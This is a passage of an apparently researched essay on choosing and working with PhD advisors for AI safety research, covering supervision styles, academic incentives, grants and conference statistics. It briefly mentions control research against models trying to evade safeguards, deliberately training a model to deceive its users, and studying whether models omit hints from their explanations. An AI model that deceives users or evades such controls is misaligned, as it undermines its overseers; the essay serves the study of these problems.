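When David Krueger ran his group at Cambridge, he had no alignment agenda as such and tried to help his seven PhD students drive their own research. He said he looked for talented people who understood machine learning and cared about the problem, put them together and waited to see what happened. Freedman described Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) similarly in 2021, as a collection of half-formed student research agendas. Most of these were about how an AI system could learn what people want from their feedback or behaviour, but at least one student worked on interpretability and another on game theory.

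In both groups, students who set their own research direction had people around them who cared about AI risk and could criticise that direction. A student with a hands-off advisor in a translation lab has the same freedom but lacks those critics.

Gleave thinks a student with a hands-off advisor can work on almost any topic and has enough time to pursue two or more ambitious, risky agendas. He also warns that some students struggle without structure, and that many waste the opportunity on safe, incremental work. Alex Turner's PhD is an example of how this can happen even to a successful student. Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, found a new advisor who would let him work on AI safety, was prepared to lose his funding over it, and finished with two NeurIPS spotlight papers. Looking back, he thought he had stayed with comfortable problems because proving new theorems felt good, and that he should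 have stopped working on two of his main topics, impact measures and power-seeking, much earlier. In 2019 a colleague suggested that he draw up an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem, but he put it off because he didn't feel ready.

PhD students who work more independently of their advisors don't necessarily publish less. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) grouped computer scientists by how independent they were of their advisors. The most independent had written 49 per cent of their PhD papers with their advisor, compared with 69 per cent for the least independent, yet both groups averaged about four papers during the PhD. Advisors may give more freedom to students who already know what they are doing, so these figures don't show that leaving students alone makes them productive.

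Directed supervision can leave a student little room for their own ideas. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* warns that professors sometimes hire a student to carry out one project on a grant, and argues that this removes the most attractive part of a PhD. Before accepting an offer, a student should ask whether the supervisor has a clear plan for them and would reject most of the student's own ideas.

A student can also work under one style and then the other. Gleave advises new students to start by getting close, frequent feedback from a postdoc, a senior student or a junior professor with plenty of time. He thinks it is fine at this stage to work on other people's ideas, including ones unrelated to safety, but that students should switch mostly to their own ideas after a year or two. In many well-run labs, this switch happens through a kind of apprenticeship.

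A hands-off advisor suits someone who has already led a research project, has a question in mind and knows several people who will criticise the work. It is a bad choice for someone straight from an undergraduate degree who has never finished a project, particularly in a small lab. Dettmers (2020), in *how to pick your grad school*, warned that joining a tiny group with a distant advisor leads to five uncertain, lonely and stressful years. A beginner needs an advisor who leaves the choice of topic open but reads the drafts. Applicants should ask about those two things separately, because an advisor described as "hands-off" may be giving students freedom or neglecting them.

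### Labs that teach bad habits

The commenter on Gleave's essay who complained about bad methods in PhDs also thought that some programmes give students incentives to commit fraud and encourage them to treat ideas as property to fight over. The commenter concluded that students should take almost any other job if their only option is an advisor who doesn't produce clear, honest, high-quality research or doesn't treat colleagues with integrity.

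Gleave agreed with much of this. He wrote that some labs put publishing above everything, ignore fraud or quietly pass over results that fail to replicate, and that students should never join one. He thought there were enough honest and capable advisors that nobody needed to compromise. But he rejected the conclusion about other jobs. He argued that students pick up habits such as using baselines and repeating runs even without an outstanding advisor, and that they can learn from other people in the department.

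Gleave admitted that students with flawed advisors may have turned out well partly because PhD programmes select people who could have done well anywhere. He is also more likely to meet students who stayed in research than those who gave up.

His reply is more convincing if the advisor is mediocre than if the advisor is dishonest. A good postdoc can teach the student to run an experiment with five random seeds if the translation professor is careless about statistics. But a professor who expects students to run five seeds and report only the best one is teaching them to misreport results, and will also write their reference. The student would then have to fight their advisor to do honest work, and almost any job with an honest manager would probably be better training.

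The commenter with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience thought it too harsh to single out academia for bad thinking and fraud, which occur in every field. They worried more about how advisors treat people. They said most advisors were too stressed to spend much time on training, and that nobody should start a PhD without a very good idea of how their advisor treats students.

### Comparing three invented offers

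Suppose the faithfulness student has three offers. The first is from a well-known safety researcher with a group of twenty, who can spare half an hour every other week. The second is from a professor of natural language processing who doesn't worry much about AI risk but is happy to supervise the thesis and meets each student for an hour every week. The third is from a new assistant professor who is interested in safety and offers two hours a week, but needs students to help with the papers that will decide the professor's promotion.

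Two hours is generous, but some mentors offer more. Casper, now an assistant professor at Harvard himself, offers more than two hours of one-to-one meetings a week to the people he mentors through MATS, although that programme is much shorter than a PhD. Effective Thesis says that early-career academics have more reason to be engaged supervisors and to get students through quickly, while established ones often allow more autonomy.

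The table shows each offer's scores, from 1 to 5, on Gleave's tests. The hours are calculated as if meetings continued all year, so the real totals would be a little lower.

| | Busy safety advisor | Attentive advisor in a related field | New assistant professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one hours a year | 13 | 52 | 104 |
| Quality as a researcher | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Quality as a mentor | 2 | 5 | 4 |
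| Interest in safety | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Freedom to choose projects | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total with equal weights | **4.0** | 3.75 | 3.5 |
| Total with mentoring at 40%, the rest at 20% each | 3.6 | **4.0** | 3.6 |
| Total with mentoring and interest at 40% each, the rest at 10% each | 3.7 | 3.6 | **3.8** |

With equal weights, the busy safety advisor scores highest. Raising the weight on mentoring from 25 to 31 per cent, and reducing the other three equally, puts the language-processing professor ahead. The assistant professor scores highest only if the student cares a lot about mentoring and interest in safety, and much less about an advisor's record and the freedom to choose projects.

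The first offer provides only 13 hours of meetings a year, half of Gleave's minimum, and the averages hide this. An advisor's interest in safety can't make up for missing meetings, so the student should check each offer against the minimum before adding up scores. This check would rule out the safety advisor unless someone else in the group can fill the gap. If a postdoc agrees to meet the student for an hour every other week, the total rises to 39 hours. Raising the mentoring score from 2 to 3 to reflect this would bring the safety advisor level with the language-processing professor, even when mentoring counts for 40 per cent. The student would then need to know how long the postdoc's contract lasts.

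*Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022), a study of research groups in general, found that researchers trained in big groups were less likely to go on to train students of their own. Those who did, however, trained more students and received more citations a year than those from small groups. A confident student with other sources of help might reasonably accept that risk. A beginner would be safer following the advice Jan Leike gave while at DeepMind, in the interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, to find a supervisor who will have a lot of time for them.

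The scores are guesses. With equal weights, the busy safety advisor and the language-processing professor are only a quarter of a point apart, and a one-point mistake in a single score would close that gap. Another call to a former student is likely to help more than adjusting the weights.

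## How academic incentives shape the projects advisors endorse

A capable and attentive advisor can still steer a student away from the project that would most reduce risk from AI. Advisors need papers, grants and students who go on to good jobs, and a project can help with all of these without making advanced AI any safer.

### How career rewards reach the student

The pressure on advisors begins with conference reviewers. In announcing their 2027 submission rules, ICLR's organisers explained that reviewers judge whether convincing evidence supports a paper's main claims (correctness) and whether its finding is new, unexpected and important (significance). The organisers call significance "entirely subjective" and a matter of the research community's shared taste. A paper that matters a great deal for AI risk can therefore fail on significance if its few reviewers aren't concerned about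 that risk.

Universities rely on these verdicts. ICLR's organisers say that publication helps institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power, because the impact of research often takes years to show. Tenure is a permanent appointment, which US universities usually grant or refuse after about six years. In *How Will We Judge?*, Lance Fortnow (2026) repeats a saying that "Deans can't read but they can count", and adds that computer scientists too often count papers as well. When he chaired a computer science department, he had job candidates upload a single paper so that his colleagues would have something to read, and he isn't sure they always read it. He thinks the reliance on metrics has led students and young professors to publish many papers that are just good enough for a conference to accept.

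Tenure committees and grant panels both look at an advisor's publication record, and grant panels also consider whether a proposal fits the funder's call. Students run most of the experiments in a machine learning lab, so the advisor depends largely on them to satisfy both groups. The advisor therefore has reason to ask whether a student's proposed topic will produce a paper before the tenure file or the grant report is due.

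Deadlines also favour short projects. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS each take submissions once a year, so a lab that aims for all three has a deadline every few months. A student who needs eighteen months to find the right question will miss four or five deadlines while labmates submit.

Praise has a slower effect. Suppose the student who studies faithfulness shows the translation professor a clean graph of how often models fail to mention a hint. The professor gets interested, suggests testing two more models and mentions the next deadline. A week later the student asks whether anyone can learn much about dangerous plans from trivia questions. The professor agrees that it's a good question but doesn't suggest a next step. The professor never forbids anything, but after a year of such meetings the student will probably bring more graphs.

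A graduate student at MIT who works on catastrophic biological risks has warned other students that academic incentives lead even the best people to chase status unless they decide beforehand what they want from the degree. The student also thought these incentives were harder to notice than a company's, because everyone at a company knows it has to make money.

Like the advisor, a safety-focused student needs papers, which help with graduating and finding a job. But the student also needs practice at choosing important questions, and results that someone could use to make AI safer. Early in the PhD, the student's and advisor's needs mostly coincide, because a beginner learns a lot from getting any careful experiment through peer review. Later they diverge. For example, a fourth paper using the same method on newer models still helps an advisor building a tenure case, but the student may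 learn little from it.

### Which safety subjects appear at the main conferences

Three subjects account for 61 per cent of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count described earlier, while some subjects that safety researchers consider central hardly appear.

| Subject | What it involves | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out how a model reaches its answers from what happens inside it | 657 | 28.2% |
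| Alignment training | Training models to behave as their developers intend | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Making models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 298 | 12.8% |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical and philosophical theory of how goal-directed agents reason and choose | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control | Safeguards meant to work even if the model is trying to get round them | 9 | 0.4% |
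| Model organisms | Deliberately giving a model a harmful trait in order to study it | 5 | 0.2% |

These figures cover only accepted papers, so they can't show whether reviewers are more likely to reject papers on the rare subjects. The three conferences accept between 20 and 30 per cent of submissions overall. Nine acceptances on control would be in line with that rate if researchers had submitted 36 papers, but far below it if they had submitted 300. ICLR makes rejected papers and their reviews public, so someone could settle the question for that conference by sorting the rejected papers in the same way.

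Many researchers in the rare subjects may never submit to these conferences. A mathematician working on agent foundations, for example, might prefer another kind of venue. Control and model organisms are also young subjects, and safety researchers began using those names only around 2023.

The classifier also undercounts some subjects because it gives each paper only one label. If a team trains a model to deceive its users and then looks inside it for signs of the deception, the paper could be labeled interpretability, scheming and deception, or model organisms, but it is counted under only one of them. The faithfulness study could plausibly go under interpretability or monitoring.

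Researchers in control run experiments, often on current language models, yet the subject has a third as many papers as agent foundations. This is hard to reconcile with the view that reviewers only want experiments. Control's age, the single label and its researchers' habits probably explain more of the low count than its method does. A poor fit with the conferences is a more plausible explanation for the agent foundations count, since that subject is older and mostly theoretical.

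An advisor may be wary of a rare subject, regardless of why it is rare. An advisor can judge what a successful interpretability paper needs by looking at the 657 that were accepted, but only nine accepted papers were on control, so the advisor has few precedents for a control paper and can't easily guess who would review it.

The mix of subjects also changes over the course of a PhD. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Tests for dangerous capabilities, work on scheming and deception, and monitoring all began with almost no papers. Three-quarters of the 2,328 papers date from 2025 and 2026, so an advisor who thought in 2022 that a safety topic would never get published might well disagree now.

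### Whether academia suits long-term safety work

Some people in the field think that publishing pressure makes universities a bad place for the most important research. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, called for safety to become a respected academic field, and several commenters disagreed. One argued that researchers who have to publish will study what they can with current systems and neglect longer-term work with uncertain results. The commenter also expected them to pick subproblems they can solve quickly, without trying to understand the core difficulties. By that argument, the faithfulness student would publish the rate of omitted hints and never reach the harder question about dangerous plans.

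The same commenter expected advanced AI to be quite different from the machine learning systems of the time, and so thought that many small results about those systems would add up to little. That premise looks weaker now, because the most capable systems of 2026 are still large language models, but the complaint about easy subproblems doesn't depend on it.

The post's author replied that academic work requires well-defined problems and concrete solutions, which the field needed. Publishing gives researchers quick feedback and forces them to show that something works. The author accepted that some people would end up optimising for the wrong target, but thought this was better than being unable to measure much progress. One critic answered that wanting good problems doesn't produce them, and that the field lacked an agreed framing of alignment because researchers were still looking for the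 right one. Another suspected that anyone able to break alignment into useful simpler problems might already have done the hardest part.

One participant proposed that the safety community state problems and academics solve them. The participant's precedent was ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, setting off the deep learning boom. A critic objected that mechanistic interpretability had been well defined for two years, yet company researchers had still made most of the progress. The participant replied that SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a model's predictions, came from universities.

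The conference count partly supports the case for academia. Interpretability has become the largest safety subject at the main conferences, and the growth in safety papers has come mostly from authors with no link to safety organisations. Academics did take up a safety problem once they could run experiments on it. But a count of papers can't show who made the important discoveries. One participant who expected universities to provide better mentoring than nonprofits also expected university students to "mostly work on irrelevant problems while in academia".

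A PhD student in machine learning at Berkeley replied differently. The student had also worked in quantitative finance and at industrial AI labs, and had found serious problems with incentives in all three. At one trading firm, groups earned more if their own strategies looked less risky, so they swapped strategies and collected higher pay without changing the firm's overall risk. The student thought a PhD compared well. Universities rarely dismiss PhD students, some advisors allow almost any topic, and after three to five years the student only has to convince a panel of experts that the work was worth a degree. But the student thought a field may not reward work that falls between disciplines or explains existing research, however useful it is.

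That defence depends on having a permissive advisor, and the Berkeley student acknowledged that many advisors are not permissive. Gleave and colleagues' point that universities judge professors by their students' success is also only a partial defence. Being judged this way gives advisors a good reason to help students publish, but an advisor who sincerely wants a student to get a faculty job may also discourage an important topic that hiring committees won't recognise.

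The post's author and one of the main critics eventually agreed to judge case by case whether a project belongs in a university, a company, a nonprofit or with an independent researcher. For a student, the advisor's attitude to the particular project therefore matters more than any general verdict on academia.

### Grants and the topics they favour

Students have to fit their research to the grant that pays them, so a funder's call for proposals can determine a student's topic before they arrive. A professor with spare money can let a student spend a year on another question, but spare money has become harder to find in the US.

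The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic science, was on course to make about 6,100 new awards in the fiscal year ending in September 2026. That was the lowest number in over 40 years, about 30 per cent below 2025 and 46 per cent below the average for 2021 to 2024, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese report of an article in Nature. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) also describes mass cancellations of existing grants since President Trump returned to office.

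Part of the fall came from money that NSF held back. This came to $1.4 billion over the year, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). NSF also began funding most new grants in full upfront. A five-year, $1 million grant might once have taken $200,000 from the first year's budget, but it now takes the whole million, so the same money starts one project instead of five.

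AI professors may have lost less funding than others. 文 reports that, according to an anonymous NSF employee, most of the first $1 billion held back went to a programme covering fields such as AI and advanced materials. NSF's six traditional research directorates lost 16 per cent of their budget between 2024 and 2026, according to Widder (2026), in *IMHO*. Social sciences lost 40 per cent, which matters for students who want a political scientist to supervise their work on AI governance. But this money is for AI in general, and a professor who follows it may have less room for a safety project.

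Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) suggests that Congress could restore NSF funding through its spending bills, but that this might take years.

Safety funders also steer topics. In August 2026, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service, for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. The credits could pay for the faithfulness student's experiments but not the student's stipend, so the student would still owe time to the translation grant. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered money, office space and computing power, with priority for AI-first projects whose members would work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* set aside about $10 million for work on how countries other than the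 US and China could make AI safer, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. The Foresight and Astralis calls closed in October.

What a funder pays for affects whether the money changes anyone's research. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* predicted that a university given money for a professorship in safety would spend it on whatever its professors were already doing and add the word "safety" to the press release. A funder that pays for a specific project can at least judge that project beforehand.

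### New rules as AI makes papers cheap

Counting papers makes less sense when AI can help produce them quickly. ICLR received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to *Explaining the New Policies* from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC worried that authors would use AI to solve open problems and submit solutions they couldn't explain.

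For 2027, STOC limits each author to five submissions, and the organisers post submissions publicly with the authors' names. An author must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Even with these rules, STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

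In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow worries that STOC's limit of five papers per author could hurt students with an active advisor. A professor who works with seven students can put their name on only five papers, and the student whose topic interests the professor least might have to wait. ICLR's limit of 20 papers per author will affect few advisors, since fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors exceeded it the year before. ICLR's other new rule matters more to beginners, who may submit only one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors. Including an established advisor as an author removes that restriction, which gives the advisor a little more influence over what the student submits.

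Hiring practices could change more than conferences. Fortnow reports that a group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on, chosen by the candidate. Committees would also test how well candidates understand those works, for instance through a blackboard talk. Students starting a PhD now would have little reason to write many papers for such a committee.

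The proposal is only advice, and it comes from theorists, while most safety students work in machine learning. It also concerns hiring rather than tenure, so an untenured advisor could endorse it and still face a tenure committee that counts papers.

### Three proposals and two advisors

Suppose the faithfulness student brings three thesis proposals to an untenured advisor and a tenured one. The first is a benchmark, a standard set of questions with planted hints for comparing many models. The second is an interpretability study to find the internal activity through which a hint changes the answer. The third is a conceptual analysis of when a model would have to write out its reasoning to carry out a dangerous plan. The figures in the table are invented, and the chances of acceptance allow for resubmission.

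| | Benchmark | Interpretability study | Conceptual analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of work | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Chance that a main conference accepts the paper | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Expected papers per year | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Untenured advisor | Approves it at once | Approves it as a later project | Advises against it |
| Tenured advisor | Asks what it adds to existing benchmarks | Approves it | Approves it if someone qualified can criticise and examine it |

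If the untenured advisor's tenure file is due in two years, work like the benchmark would add about two papers to it, work like the interpretability study would add about one, and the conceptual analysis would probably add none. An advisor who prefers the benchmark isn't necessarily being cynical, since the student will need publications too.

Tenure removes only one of these pressures. Tenured advisors still have to win grants and help students find jobs. One whose NSF grant has just ended may be stricter about projects than a new professor with start-up money from the university. It therefore helps for a student to ask who would pay for the project as well as whether the advisor has tenure.

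The proposed hiring rule would help the interpretability study most. Over four years, a student producing only benchmarks could expect about five papers, compared with two from interpretability. If a committee considers only three papers per candidate, the gap shrinks to three against two, and the committee might well prefer the two deeper papers. The conceptual analysis gains almost nothing, because reviewers may not value it at all.

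The student might rank the projects in the reverse order of the untenured advisor. If the conceptual analysis showed that hints in trivia questions reveal little about dangerous plans, the benchmark would need different questions and the interpretability study would need a different target. Even an advisor who rejects the analysis as a thesis might agree to let the student spend a month on it before building the benchmark.

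## Working with an advisor who does not share the student's interests

An advisor may turn down a safety project because they know too little about the subject to supervise it, think the problem is unimportant, doubt that a conference would accept the paper, or need the student for work that a grant already funds. Only doubt about the problem's importance is a mismatch of interests, and it is the hardest of the four to fix. For the other three, an outside reader can supply expertise, a few accepted papers can ease doubts about publishing, and other funding can replace the grant.

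### Finding the reason for a refusal

Alex Turner was a second-year student with a paid research post in computational chemistry when he wanted to move into AI safety. His advisor disagreed with him about the importance of preparing safety measures for more advanced AI. Turner's account, *Swimming Upstream*, describes how he spent weeks preparing to discuss the move with his advisor, who argued against both the move and alignment research in general but respected his decision. A commenter who had spent years proving theorems had an easier time, because their advisors knew nothing about AI and had no real opinion on whether safety was important.

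A student can often find the reason by asking what would happen if one obstacle disappeared. The answers in the table are invented.

| Possible reason | Question for the advisor | Answer that suggests this reason | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little expertise | "If someone who knows this literature read my drafts, would you supervise it?" | "Yes. Whom do you have in mind?" | Add a mentor |
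| Doubt about importance | "What result would make this worth doing?" | "I can't think of one." | Connect it to a problem the advisor cares about |
| Fear that it won't publish | "Would you agree if I showed you three similar papers from ICML?" | "Send them to me." | Run a small pilot and outline the paper |
| A grant for another topic | "If my stipend came from somewhere else, would you say yes?" | "Tomorrow." | Find a topic that fits the grant, or alternate projects |

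An advisor's first reason for objecting to a safety project may be a polite excuse. A professor who finds AI risk silly may blame the grant to avoid an argument. If the student finds other money and the professor raises a new objection, the grant was not the main problem. Older students in the lab may also remember what happened the last time someone proposed an unusual project.

### Honest framing and misdescription

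If the advisor doubts that a project matters, the student can look for a present problem that the same work would help solve. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* describes how a PhD student in Tübingen tried different ways of introducing the subject in 100 to 200 conversations. Academics took AI safety more seriously when the student presented it as a technical problem, such as interpretability, than when the conversation began with human extinction. They responded best to suggestions close to their own research, such as reward design for someone in reinforcement learning, and they gave papers more weight than blog posts.

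Most of these academics were PhD students, and the few professors were quicker to dismiss the problem. Professors today may need less persuading, since the account dates from 2022 and its author had already found such conversations much easier than three years earlier.

The faithfulness study has an obvious use in a translation lab today. People who check a model's translations may rely on its explanations to decide which sentences need attention. If the explanations leave out what drove the choice of words, the checkers will focus on the wrong sentences. The student can honestly make this case to the professor. But a second purpose needs its own experiments, and reviewers may care only about that half of the paper.

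This kind of framing is honest if both purposes are real and the planned experiments serve both. It is misleading if the student promises something the project won't test, such as better translations, or hides a purpose that would have changed the advisor's decision. It is fine to leave extinction out of a first email, but not to deny an interest in it when the professor asks. Grants require more care because the funder paid for particular work. A student who reports hours spent on trivia questions as translation research is misleading the funder, even if the advisor doesn't mind.

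It may help to imagine the professor reading the student's private notes on the project. The professor might be surprised by the emphasis but should recognise the same experiments and claims.

Researchers also misdescribe other work as safety work. The Tübingen student found that many academics would rather make their existing topic sound like safety than change it, and admitted doing the same. A student who has drifted into ordinary translation research may be tempted to do this when applying to a safety funder.

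### How far to move from the advisor's topic

Another response is to choose a topic where the student's and advisor's interests overlap. The faithfulness student could add a note to the prompt saying that the client prefers a particular wrong word, then check whether the model uses that word and whether its explanation mentions the note. The professor has already published on how models explain their word choices and could help with every part of this. This project is less directly relevant to safety, because concealing the reason for a word choice is not dangerous in itself. The theory of impact therefore needs an extra step to connect translations to dangerous plans.

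Several large studies have examined how students fare depending on how close their topics are to their advisors'. *Research independence* (2024) covers 42,630 science and engineering theses defended in France between 2004 and 2013. It measures independence as the distance between a thesis abstract and the closest abstract among the supervisor's papers from the same period, as calculated by a language-processing algorithm. For example, one professor had published on inflatable tubes. One student's thesis, on the buckling of pressurised tubes, was slightly closer to the professor's work than average, while another's, on marine growth on offshore structures, was about two standard deviations further away than average.

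The distance between a student's research interests and their supervisor's had little association with whether the student stayed in academia. Overall, 49 per cent stayed, and each extra standard deviation of distance was associated with a rise of one percentage point. Most of the difference was between the quarter of students closest to their supervisors and everyone else. Among those who stayed, an extra standard deviation was associated with 0.13 more papers over five years, compared with an average of 5.7. It was also associated with about 8 per cent fewer citations per paper and a slightly lower chance of a post abroad.

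Students who published at least one paper during the PhD were 31 percentage points more likely to stay in academia. This exaggerates the benefit, because the study counted people as academics if they later published from a university, and people who have published once are likely to do so again. Still, students who have a paper and a topic far from their advisor's seem to be in a much better position than those who have a close topic and no paper.

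*Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance*, by Ding, Liu and colleagues, is less encouraging for independent students. It followed 11,289 new biomedical faculty in the US through their first ten years. Those whose research overlapped more with their advisor's won more grants, published more and received more citations. The researchers attribute this mainly to tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to pass on in writing. However, everyone in the sample had become a professor, so the data can't show what happened to students who didn't.

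Students may do best when their topics are moderately distant from their advisor's. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) analysed over 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, and found that mentees' citations were highest at a moderate distance from the mentor's topics. The most successful mentees often began in a mentor's secondary topics, which take up a smaller share of the mentor's papers, and then moved on to new ones. For the faithfulness student, the professor's few papers on explanations would be a secondary topic. But the regression behind this result included only people with careers of at least 30 years, and citations don't measure whether research reduced any risk.

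Differences like these may come from how students and advisors choose each other. In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2025) studied roughly 8,000 economics PhDs from eight elite US universities and found that students whose research was closer to their advisor's published more. When they compared whole universities over time, to reduce the effect of strong students choosing strong advisors, they found much weaker evidence that advisors' characteristics caused students' success.

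*Do Thesis Topics Matter?* (Pavliuk, 2026) used survey answers from 1,539 doctoral students at 161 Russian universities about their experience. Strong personal interest in the topic predicted confidence about the thesis defence almost four times as strongly as a match with the supervisor's research did. The two predicted good interaction with the supervisor about equally. Russian students fix their topics early and have little support beyond the supervisor, much like a safety-focused student alone in a translation lab. But the students rated both their topics and their experience, and a contented student may rate everything highly.

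None of these studies looks at machine learning. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* covers computer science and links continued collaboration with the advisor after the PhD to less academic success, but it concerns co-authorship rather than topic. When an advisor has never published on a student's topic, such as faithfulness, the studies also can't show whether the advisor is curious about it or resents discussing it.

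### Splitting time and bringing in other people

If the student and advisor cannot agree on a project that overlaps both their interests, the student can alternate between the advisor's projects and their own. This works well when a grant has clear deliverables, but it leaves less time for safety research. A UK student with 42 months of funding who spends the first year on the advisor's project and then splits the remaining time equally has 15 months for safety. Lewis Hammond, who was halfway through a UK PhD when he spoke on the AI Safety Support panel, already found the PhD far too short and said students generally need a concrete reason to extend one.

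Working on safety on the side requires the least agreement from the advisor. Stephen Casper told the same panel that a survey paper or a good blog post could be a real contribution to a field as young as AI safety. He recommended picking a subfield, reading and taking notes on 40 or 50 papers, and then producing something such as a research proposal or a review. He said he would trade any class he had taken for one of these projects. But a student who spends five hours a week on safety for 46 weeks a year gets only 230 hours, which is less than six full working weeks, and does most of that work tired and without the advisor's comments.

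When an advisor lacks expertise the student needs, the natural response is to add a mentor. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields and found that those with several PhD supervisors went on to train more students of their own than those with one. Scientists whose supervisors came from different specialisms were more likely to train many students, but also more likely to train none.

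*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* found that life scientists were more likely to continue in research if their work resembled that of each mentor, but less likely if the mentors' work resembled each other's. This hints that the faithfulness student would do better with a safety researcher as the additional mentor than with another translation professor, provided the thesis draws on both fields. However, the student would have to reconcile conflicting advice.

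A student who visits another group can talk every day with people who care about the problem. Turner took a summer internship at CHAI, the Berkeley centre, after applying with a research proposal that grew out of twenty minutes of thinking about a published safety problem. The internship gave him a collaborator there and a project. A visit also takes the student away from grant-funded work for months, and the project may stall once the student returns to a lab where nobody else works on it. It helps to agree before the visit on who will keep reading the student's drafts afterwards.

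### Learning on other people's projects first

Gleave and colleagues advise students to begin with other people's projects and switch to their own after a year or two, which also makes a mismatch with the advisor matter less early on. During the first stage, students read about safety alongside their projects, keep a list of ideas without worrying whether they are good, and try to predict how several researchers, not just their advisor, would judge a project. When they switch, they choose ideas that both they and the advisor think are strong. Later they try to combine separate projects into a research agenda with a distinct perspective.

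The translation professor is well suited to the first stage, when the student has to learn to build, run and write up experiments. Moving on to the student's own ideas is harder. A professor who is pleased with a student's translation papers has no particular reason to end the arrangement, so the two should agree early on when it will end. A two-year first stage also takes up more than half of a 42-month studentship, though a student who arrives with research experience can shorten it.

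Students on this plan can forget why they agreed to it. One doctoral student advising others in AI safety suggested treating popular work as a trade, in which students work on something the research community values and the community becomes more willing to listen to them later. The same student warned against absorbing other people's views of what matters while doing this work. Beginners should also avoid telling themselves that a project "might help with safety" when its real value is what they will learn from it.

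Turner's experience shows that this danger remains even when an advisor allows safety work. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he describes deciding to become respected first because he didn't yet trust his own judgment. He came to worry about upvotes and leaving himself open to criticism, and he studied topology partly because he felt he needed to catch up with better-known researchers. He later called one such habit "cowardice and social anxiety, dressed up as prudence and skepticism."

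This compromise can still be worthwhile. Turner regretted his power-seeking work, but a commenter disagreed, saying that the formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference for machine learning researchers than earlier, informal writing and had helped explain the risk to them. Respectable publications had attracted some attention, even if Turner was right that the theorems themselves would not solve alignment.

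Before starting a project based on the advisor's interests, a student could write down its purpose, such as learning to run controlled experiments or earning a reference, and when it should end. Rereading this six months later, preferably with someone outside the lab, makes it harder to invent a safety purpose afterwards. Turner's method is to imagine that a decision has turned out badly a year later and ask why. It works for a decision to stay on a project as well as a decision to leave one.

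### Supervising a topic outside one's field

People in AI safety have disagreed about how useful a professor's general research skill is for safety research. In a 2020 online discussion, a post on universities' contribution to safety argued that universities had many more senior researchers who could train juniors. A critic replied that most people doing safety research at universities had advisors without very smart thoughts on long-term alignment. The writer answered that the disagreement might depend on how well general AI research skills transfer to alignment, and admitted assuming that they transfer fairly well. Another participant could imagine research losing anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of its usefulness when the researcher isn't thinking about extinction.

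Nobody in the exchange had data on advisors, and it took place before language models made much experimental work possible for academics. But it raises a practical question for a professor today about which parts of the project their skills cover.

The translation professor can judge baselines and repeated runs as well here as on any other topic, and can check whether the conclusion goes beyond the data. They can also tell the student when an explanation makes no sense. A reader from outside the subject is useful for this because the student can't rely on shared assumptions.

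Someone who works in AI safety has to judge whether the question is new, whether the test measures what safety researchers mean by faithfulness, and whether the answer would matter. The professor should tell the student this plainly and help find someone in the field to read the work. A professor who dismisses the student's theory of impact without knowing the field misleads the student as much as one who approves it out of politeness.

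Differences in habits can cause as much trouble as gaps in knowledge. *Occupying the space between disciplines*, from the University of Bristol's teaching institute (BILT), notes that fields differ in how often supervisors and students meet, and that examiners may know only one of the fields. The University of Leicester (2024) recommends an initial meeting of everyone involved. Supervisors bring their key publications, and the student brings a summary of earlier work and an outline proposal. Leicester also suggests that supervisors occasionally meet beforehand to agree on a common response, and says that a secondary supervisor must contribute real expertise.

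The professor could hold that meeting in the first week and use the rest of the month to settle how they will work together. i2Insights' *Navigating inter- and transdisciplinary PhD supervision* offers questions to bring out each side's assumptions, expectations and working styles, and recommends returning to them later. For the faithfulness student, the most useful questions would be how many hours the grant requires, who reads which drafts and how quickly, and what would make the professor stop the project.

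The student and professor will learn more from adding a small task in the same month than from discussion alone. In the UK Council for Graduate Education's *Sample Reflective Account*, a supervisor describes setting mini-projects for students who are unsure how to begin, and changing approach as they become more independent. Reproducing one published faithfulness result would work well, because the professor would see how the student handles an experiment and the student would learn what kind of comments to expect.

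Professors should also plan for the topic to change. A supervisor quoted in Edinburgh Napier University's *Students sacrifice a lot to do their PhD* recalls offering every student a project, and every one of them returned after about six months with a slightly different idea. The supervisor saw listening to these ideas as part of the job. A review at six months would give students a scheduled time to raise them.

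### From a refusal to a plan in twelve months

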